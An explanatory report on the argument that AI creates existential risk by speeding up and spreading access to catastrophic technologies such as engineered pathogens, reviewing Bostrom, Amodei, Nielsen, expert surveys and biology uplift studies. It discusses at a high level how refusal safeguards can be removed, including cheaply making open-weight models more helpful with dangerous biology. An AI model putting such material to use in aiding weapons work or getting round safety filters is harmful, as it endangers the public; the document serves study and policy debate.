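# The argument from catastrophic tools: AI-enabled dangerous technology as an existential risk

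## What the argument says and how it is built

The argument from catastrophic tools holds that artificial intelligence endangers humanity through other technologies. AI would help people invent weapons and other destructive techniques sooner, and would make those techniques accessible to people who could not have managed them alone. The argument appears under that name in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a blog post that sets out each argument in a few numbered steps. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, published the post, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, on 13 August 2024.

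The fuller statement is *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a page on the AI Impacts wiki that Grace wrote with Young and Josh Hart. Grace last changed it on 9 August 2024, and a notice at the top describes it as incomplete. The page is a sketch, and readers have to supply some of the logical steps.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in 2013. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that his wording covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, while most writing on AI narrows it to humanity. AI Impacts' wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* uses a close variant, which covers extinction or drastic limits on human influence over the long-run future.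 A global catastrophe kills a very large number of people, but humanity could still recover from it. For example, a weapon that killed one person in five would cause a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A catastrophic tool is any technology other than AI that could cause a global catastrophe or worse if someone used or released it.

Most of the better-known arguments about AI and extinction turn on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. In the first argument on AI Impacts' list, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them. The argument from catastrophic tools applies even to AI systems that do exactly what they are told, because a malicious or careless user could still cause a catastrophe with them.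 In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, supposes that AI systems do what humans want and argues that the danger of misuse remains.

AI Impacts' summary, in slightly different words, runs as follows.

1. Some technologies other than AI appear possible that would put humanity at risk if anyone developed them.
2. AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies of this kind.
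3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. Therefore the development of AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The steps before the conclusion can be called possibility, speed and access. AI Impacts says that Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio have discussed the argument favourably.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is much older than modern AI. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. The *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, treats the speech as an early precedent. Russell was thinking of states, and he proposed abolishing war as the remedy.

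Bill Joy shifted the worry from states to individuals in the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in 2000, when Joy was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) summarised the essay's main concern as destructive self-replication, made possible by advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought these fields more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction, because nobody would need a massive research establishment to work in them. In the passage that Amodei quotes, Joy recalls that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and predicts that the newer technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials". Joy also began to examine how the world might give up certain technologies. The Register found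 the proposed verification regime impractical and doubted Joy's predictions about robotics, citing the relative failure of artificial intelligence, a reason that is weaker today.

Joy's argument already included most of the access premise, but it treated robots as one more hazard alongside the others. AI Impacts describes AI as making the other hazards arrive sooner and spread further.

The most careful earlier version of the argument is an academic paper, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

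To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. But nothing known in 1933 ruled out a bomb made from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. If that had been possible, Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but other physicists would have found it. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students barred from the subject would have tried to guess why. Before long anyone with a grudge or a delusion could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people some would have.

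The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

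Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This report calls that a global catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe but uses the lower threshold, because the paper is about whether drastic surveillance and world governance could ever be justified, and a threat short of extinction is enough to raise that question. Anyone who cites the paper in support of AI Impacts' conclusion is therefore citing an argument for a weaker claim.

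Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that capabilities which make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a continuum and thinks much disagreement about existential risk comes from people's different positions on it.

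### The four versions

AI Impacts' wiki page divides the argument into four versions. A June 2024 draft of AI Impacts' list still treated the vulnerable world, the empowerment of lone actors and catastrophic accidents as separate arguments. The four versions share a conclusion, but they do not all rest on the same premises, and only some require anyone to intend harm.

**Faster discovery.** People can already name technologies that might threaten humanity, and AI Impacts gives molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues as examples. If some are foreseeable, there are probably others, such as new weapons, computer attacks, and ways of manipulating people. AI will probably make all of them arrive sooner, and risks are more threatening when people face them sooner. This version of the argument depends on speed. It does not require malice, because it does not specify how the harm would come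 about.

The step from known dangers to unknown ones is smaller than it may look. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry they could easily start one, and it could consume everything in its path. Nielsen concludes that dangerous weapons are seldom found by chance and usually come from better understanding that directs a search. If so, a large supply of artificial researchers would be likely to find them. The interval between theory and weapon can also be short. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombs existed. These examples show that not having thought of further such discoveries is poor evidence against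 them, though they don't show that any exist.

AI Impacts gives its own counterargument to this version, which is that AI supplying general intellectual labour should also speed up work on reducing risks.

**The vulnerable world.** This part of the wiki's argument is based on Bostrom's work. Technologies may be possible that give small groups extreme destructive power without giving everyone else the means to defend themselves. Some people would like to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so for other aims. Advanced AI may be such a technology or may produce one. This adds an imbalance between attack and defence to the argument about faster discovery, and it does require an agent who intends harm or is willing to risk everyone's lives. It also differs slightly from the summary, which covers only non-AI technologies, because it allows AI itself to be the weapon.

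The more destructive a technology is, the fewer people need to be able to use it for a catastrophe to happen. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they produce one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. If they produce a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, one determined group is enough. Bostrom's paper also covers technologies that tempt ordinary governments into destruction, for example by making a nuclear first strike safe for whoever launches it. The wiki page on catastrophic tools does not cover these. AI Impacts discusses standoffs of that kind under another of its ten arguments, on competition between many agents. It replies to the vulnerable-world version that the reasoning implies a higher chance of disaster but it is unclear how much higher,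 and that many technologies speed up progress, so AI is not obviously worse than the rest.

**Projects that few people would join.** Large projects have always needed many workers. This makes a project hard to carry out if most people would refuse to work on it, and harder still if others would try to stop it. A plan to commit genocide or destroy humanity faces both obstacles. If AI can do the labour, a handful of people can carry out such a plan, so one is more likely to succeed.

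This version seems the most original of the four because the safeguard it identifies is the need for other people's cooperation, not secret knowledge. A would-be destroyer may know exactly what to do and still need two hundred colleagues, any of whom might refuse or call the police. The tool doesn't have to be new, so this version could hold even if AI did nothing to speed up discovery. It does assume that someone intends to cause the destruction. AI Impacts records the counterargument that this reasoning identifies an effect without showing how strong it is.

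**Accidents.** AI accelerates the discovery of powerful technologies, and the more of them exist, the greater the risk of a catastrophic mistake, even if no one intends harm. This is the shortest version of the argument and the only one for which AI Impacts lists no counterargument. Bostrom gives a real example of this kind of error. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nine years before the test, scientists in the same field had relied on a calculation, which was correct, to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

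The four overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. AI Impacts warns that even its ten main arguments often point to the same scenarios or draw on the same evidence.

### From more danger to existential risk

If the claims about possibility, speed and access are all true, dangerous technologies will exist sooner and in more hands. That is a reason for alarm, but it doesn't establish an existential risk. That conclusion also requires that somebody uses the technology or it escapes, that the defences against it fail, and that the resulting damage is existential. None of these three steps is in the summary. The vulnerable-world version partly supplies the first two, since it includes people who want destruction and a lack of defences, but none of the versions includes an argument for the third.

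AI Impacts prints two counterarguments beside the summary:

- Even if somebody develops a technology that could cause a catastrophe, it may not be very likely that anyone will deploy it.
- Technologies catastrophic enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI.

The claim that risks are worse when they come sooner has a further gap. Bringing a danger forward raises total risk only if people meet it less prepared than they would have been. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the destructive technique and closes when protection becomes affordable. The total risk depends on how long the vulnerability stays open and how dangerous each year is. Suppose a tool would have arrived in 2050 and a good defence against it in 2060. If AI brings both forward by fifteen years, people are still exposed for ten years. If AI brings the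 tool forward by fifteen years but the defence by only five, they are exposed for twenty.

Defences might lag behind weapons, either because research on protection is slower or because the slow part of preparation is something AI does little to speed up, such as agreeing a treaty. AI Impacts also suggests that a surge of intelligent effort might uncover potentially world-ending technologies in quick succession. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says more generally that the order in which technologies arrive can make an important difference, even if every possible technology will one day exist. But a claim about order needs evidence about defences as well as weapons, and the wiki page contains none.

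How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. In a discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the arguments were all cause for concern but differed substantially in scale, and wanted to answer with probabilities. An example with invented numbers shows why that request is sensible.

Say that 200 people try to cause a catastrophe with some tool over a decade. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 1 success in 1,000 ends humanity. For small chances like these, the risk of extinction is close to the product of the three factors:

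200 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%.

Now let AI raise each person's chance of success to 1 in 500 and change nothing else:

200 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The risk has risen twentyfold but is still 0.04% for the decade. If AI also widened access, so that 600 people tried, the risk would be 0.12%. The model is crude because it holds defences fixed and assumes that AI makes attacks more likely to succeed but no deadlier.

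Over the same decade, the chance of at least one success, which might itself be a global catastrophe, rises from about 2% to about 33%. Someone could want very strict controls on AI because of this increase without believing that extinction was at all likely.

The estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on the last factor, the share of successes that end humanity. If that share were 1 in 10, the same twentyfold rise would take the risk from 0.2% to about 4%. If it were 1 in a million, the risk would go from 0.000002% to 0.00004%.

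## Who accepts the argument, and their case for it

In the example, the number of would-be attackers was fixed at 200. Dario Amodei's case for the argument is largely about why so few people have ever tried to kill on a vast scale, and why AI could change this.

### Motive and ability

Killing a very large number of people takes both motive and ability. Amodei argues that individuals and small groups pose a fairly limited risk as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

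Amodei suspects that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. Anyone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to murder strangers for no benefit. There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have orchestrated the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one.

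AI could break this pattern. Amodei imagines a model that guides someone of average ability through a technical process over weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support does. The loner would then have the virologist's skill but not the temperament or career. People who already have the expertise might also do more damage. Amodei worries most about biology, but thinks the same reasoning applies wherever causing great destruction currently takes rare skill.

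If Amodei is right that people capable of mass murder tend to be less inclined to commit it, wider access increases the danger by more than it increases the number of capable people. Suppose AI multiplies that number by 1,000. The number of people with both motive and ability grows about a thousandfold if the newcomers are no more inclined to mass murder than the specialists, and about ten-thousandfold if they are ten times as inclined. But Amodei supports the correlation with a few famous cases and a plausible description of a scientist, not with a measurement. Ivins had the kind of background that, on this account, makes such crimes unlikely.

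Amodei's case needs the access premise but not the speed premise that AI accelerates discovery, because some dangerous techniques already exist and few people can carry them out. He thinks governments and other large actors that use AI to seize power are probably a greater worry than misuse by small groups.

### Would anyone use such a weapon?

AI Impacts' counterargument that nobody might deploy such a technology is strongest when few actors have it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could.

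Amodei gives a stronger version of the objection, which he calls the best one and says he has rarely seen raised. Most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might infect the attacker, would not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It would also take months of work, and most such people may not have the patience even with AI guiding every step.

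Amodei accepts that the world may get lucky in this way but calls it "very flimsy protection". Loners' motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists are willing to spend a long time preparing, as the 9/11 hijackers did. Even if very few people want to kill as many others as possible, one of them has to act only once. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

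Some invented numbers show how much wide access matters if an attack has to happen "only once". Suppose a billion people have access to a tool, and each has a one in ten billion chance per year of attacking with it. Over a decade that gives one expected attack, and a chance of about 63% of at least one. If only 30,000 specialists had access, and each had the same chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack over the decade would be about 0.003%. Now take the objection that an attack requires patience, and suppose this deters 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise have attacked. The chance with a billion users falls from 63% to about 1%. The need for patience can therefore remove most of the risk, but only if it deters nearly everybody who would otherwise attack.

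The reply is also limited because an attack may fail. The harm Amodei has in mind here is casualties "potentially in the millions or more", which would be a global catastrophe, but the fact that one successful attack is enough to cause it has no bearing on whether humanity would survive.

Both sides can find support in the case of Aum Shinrikyo. The cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. By Nielsen's account, many were educated Japanese in their twenties and thirties, and some had significant scientific expertise. The cult at first predicted that an apocalypse in 1997 would start with a nuclear conflict between the United States and Japan, and that its members would survive as an elect. After a failed attempt to win political power in 1990, its top leaders began trying to cause the apocalypse themselves. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes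 and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. The cult carried out several attacks, which killed dozens of people and affected thousands.

To those who accept the argument, Aum shows that some people do want catastrophic weapons. Its leaders worked patiently for years and used what they made. Most members knew nothing about the weapons, which suggests that the leaders could not count on their followers' consent. AI labour would make that consent less necessary. The leaders lacked competence, which Nielsen fears AI will make much more widely available.

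A sceptic can point out that Aum had scientists, recruits, facilities and years to work, and still came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe. Perhaps they lacked something other than the kind of knowledge a chatbot can provide. Aum's leaders also expected to survive, so even this group did not want everyone dead. Nielsen notes that other apocalyptic groups have intended collective suicide, but that most of the people involved have not been especially competent.

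The evidence about motive seems solid to me, but the evidence about ability seems much weaker. Aum's case proves that a group can want mass death and prepare patiently for it, but leaves open whether better advice would have enabled Aum to succeed.

### Power, whoever holds it

Amodei's first remedy is to control what AI models will do. Anthropic trains its models to refuse and runs a separate system that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, and Amodei thinks laws may soon have to require such precautions. Nielsen shares much of Amodei's view of the danger but has far less faith in this remedy.

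Nielsen writes about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the power such systems confer, whether people or the machines wield it, and argues that nobody can separate the good uses of a deep understanding of reality from the bad ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped to produce modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might quickly uncover a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's name for a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Without AI, people might take centuries to find one, or never find it.

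Nielsen concedes that nobody knows of such a recipe, and that the idea is a more extreme variant of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers expensive and difficult technologies. Nielsen gives fire as an example for people who feel that cheap mass destruction is impossible. One person can start a fire at no cost and do millions of dollars of damage, even though the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014.

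If power is the problem, doubting that AI will ever escape human control is no reason to stop worrying. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a machine takeover implausible. More contentiously, Nielsen argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, leaves the danger in place and may bring it closer.

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its behaviour. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, developed it from the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped the product become hugely successful, and that success helped start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, have made human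 extinction or something about as bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

An obvious objection is that an aligned AI could refuse to help a mass murderer and could help everyone else build better defences. Nielsen replies to the first point that AIs without such limits are likely to proliferate. Militaries and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept limits on what their systems can discover, and developers can reuse the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones. Nielsen also cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found it cheap to make an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter, much more helpful with dangerous biology. Amodei partly agrees. The blocking systems add close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and a rival could save that money by leaving them out, which is one reason he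 wants government action.

The proliferation of capable AI systems is a much stronger objection to relying on refusal than to relying on defence. Refusal protects people only if every sufficiently capable system refuses, so one exception can be enough for it to fail. Defence requires defenders to have good enough systems early enough, but it can still work even if a would-be attacker has a similar system.

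Nielsen calls the appeal to defence the best sceptical response. Societies could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use police and intelligence agencies, with superintelligence to help them. Dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations, and Nielsen expects it to keep working in the short term, but fears a sudden technological jump that institutions can't keep up with. Such jumps can surprise even experts, as when Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also considers the counterargument that people in 5000 BCE, asked to imagine everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, would have expected ruin, yet better institutions prevented it. Nielsen responds that it would be foolish to take equally fast improvement in institutions for granted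 now.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, replied instead that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, other people's systems stop mattering and everything depends on its goals, so alignment is the right aim after all. Nielsen answers that alignment is a subsidiary goal that companies will pay for anyway, but admits that the issue is complicated.

I find the claim that alignment is not enough much stronger than the claim that it does harm. The claim about harm depends on what would have happened if no one had done alignment work, and the launch of ChatGPT is weak evidence about that. Nielsen also uses "xrisk" for events that kill hundreds of millions of people as well as for extinction, so some of the essay supports a conclusion only about global catastrophe. The disagreement is also deep. Nielsen describes a long exchange with a respected acquaintance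 who thought a vulnerable world extremely unlikely, and neither could prove their suspicions.

### What Karnofsky and Bengio wrote

AI Impacts counts Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio as favourable to the argument based on one quoted passage each. Nathan Young estimated an 80 per cent chance that the person quoted would have endorsed the argument.

In 2016, when he led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that AI could enable or accelerate enormously powerful technologies, which authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power might then use. AI Impacts quotes the passage on the wiki page. He thought that if AI sped up a powerful enough technology by enough, the potential damage was "nearly limitless" and possibly permanent. Permanent damage is closer to existential risk than the millions of casualties Amodei describes, but Karnofsky did not estimate how likely it was.

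The 2024 passage under Bengio's name is a strange endorsement. It says that some experts are concerned about AI and biological weapons, but it finds no strong evidence that the general-purpose systems of the time posed this risk, and adds only that future large-scale threats are hard to rule out. Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, may not have been speaking personally. The passage appears to come from DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), an interim report that he chaired for the British government's science department, and the report's disclaimer says it does not represent the chair's views.

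The experts in that series have since changed their assessment. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with over 100 contributors, who collectively had full discretion over the content. They write that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons, and that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices develop them. They still see substantial uncertainty about how much the overall risk has grown, and they describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables people with little expertise. Amodei's argument about motive and ability depends mostly on the second possibility.

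Bengio has signed statements that are better evidence of his own opinion than the 2024 passage. One is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on biosecurity risks at the convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which calls for safeguards against significant harm to populations around the world. Another is a joint statement that he and other leading AI scientists drew up and signed in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR (2026), a Chinese research institute whose founder took part, reported that the scientists warned that on current trends groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that they also warned that improving AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. Bengio therefore seems to accept the access premise, but none of these statements goes as far as AI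 Impacts' conclusion about existential risk.

### How the argument fares with audiences

While writing up their list of arguments, Grace and Young also tested them on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again. Their first estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11 per cent.

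In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The three arguments that raised estimates most were those about catastrophic tools, humans having incompatible values, and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new artificial agents raised estimates less, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last.

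This is weak evidence that the argument is persuasive, and no evidence that it is true. Grace calls the exercise "small and scrappy". With 500 people divided among eleven arguments, each argument had roughly 45 readers, so a few individuals could change the ranking. One of the eleven was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the three that raised estimates least. In the first round, Grace and Young had printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it.

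AI researchers have answered more careful surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest up to then, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The questionnaire also covered AI empowering dangerous groups, which Grace counts among the everyday risks, with misinformation and inequality, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. More than half of respondents thought several scenarios, including misinformation and authoritarian control, warranted substantial or extreme concern. These answers are three years old, and Grace wrote in the *FAQ* that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon.

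In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. The panel placed the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, from malware to biological weapons, among the five most severe of 24 risks. They gave it a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

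That figure supports the argument less strongly than it may seem to, because "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the percentages summarise what the panel believed and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts' answers are therefore evidence of serious concern about misuse, but at a threshold far below human extinction.

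A smaller survey offers some support for Nielsen's explanation of why people dismiss the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those invited. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Those who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to call the risks overstated. The argument from catastrophic tools also assumes that AI systems are such tools, so these respondents would need another reason to reject it. The survey doesn't show whether they had one, because none of its nine statements mentioned misuse.

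## Whether AI speeds up dangerous technology and widens access to it

Whether AI speeds up dangerous technology and widens access to it are factual questions, so expert worry isn't enough to settle them without measurement. Researchers test the access claim by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they already have, such as the internet. They need this comparison because a chatbot's answer can look alarming and still add nothing to what someone could find online in an evening.

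Most of this research concerns biology, where much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Sceptics think AI adds little to what the internet already provides, because would-be attackers lack skill, not information. Their critics think skill is less of a barrier than it sounds, and that AI and automation keep lowering it.

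### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes the sceptics' case. Written instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and language models only make them quicker to find. A novice lacks the feel for materials and equipment that biologists acquire over years of failed attempts beside someone more experienced. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than fifty tries.

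Olvera's main example is a failed attack by Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with an estimated $1 billion. Its members sprayed what they believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed nobody. They had made mistakes at several stages, each of which might have looked right on paper. But a knowledgeable adviser could have pointed out some of those mistakes in a sentence, so the case doesn't show whether the cult lacked skill or information.

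Early experiments supported the sceptics' view. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. The research institute RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with AI and plans made without it.

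Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), replying for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. To show how common these skills are, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees that Americans earned in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual contest in engineering biological systems. Unlike a person working alone and in secret, though, most of those students had teachers, as well as colleagues who might have noticed if they were making something dangerous.

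Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They warn that safety assessments that rely on the need for tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their example comes from chemistry, however, and Olvera argues that contamination is a more serious problem in biology because a stray organism in a culture multiplies, unlike a trace of the wrong chemical.

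The two sides disagree less about the future. Olvera says that none of these difficulties is permanent, and that even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expect laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day. Chan and colleagues already describe a language model whose instructions successfully directed a robot through real experiments. They also report that the best model scored 43.8 per cent on a written test of troubleshooting in virology, against 22.1 per cent for virologists answering in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that this OpenAI model, released to a few organisations in June, did better on three of four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had tested before. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), by Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, reports that AI agents could make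 initial use of specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise a user needs.

Opinion has moved too, although it is hard to say how far. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. The figure doesn't separate people who think the risk has already risen from people who only expect it to, and whether it has already risen is the point in dispute.

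### Speed

Some of the best recent evidence on speed comes from research with medical aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists had usually relied on specialised models for this, and such models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins were designed to bind, or attach, to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, with an overall success rate of 11% (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). In August, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) had described a similar effort, in which Anthropic's Claude models produced 1,320 candidates for 15 targets.

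A success rate of 11 per cent is high enough to be useful. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds.

These results show that AI can do a real part of biological research quickly, but they give much weaker support to the speed premise, which is about harmful technologies. Chan and colleagues treat designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism and building a hazardous one as distinct achievements. A dangerous pathogen would need several demanding properties at once, and binding to a target does not by itself provide any of them. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed it in the laboratory. The nearest result they describe is 16 working viruses that infect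 bacteria, which researchers used AI to design from a known virus.

Testing is also easier for a drug designer, who can send hundreds of candidates to a commercial laboratory and learn which ones work. Someone designing a weapon would have to test it in secret, and Olvera notes that no legitimate automated laboratory would take on the most dangerous work.

A model built for a beneficial purpose can still be put to harmful use. Chan and colleagues recall that researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead, and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidates. These existed only on a computer. How much time AI would save in producing a finished weapon depends on how much of the work is design. If design took one year of a ten-year project, making it instantaneous would save only that year. Nobody measured design's share of the work in the protein experiments.

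### Access: the laboratory and the computer

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be used for good or harm. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training and a lesson on using AI, but no other instruction, and nobody told them which materials they needed. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

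Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

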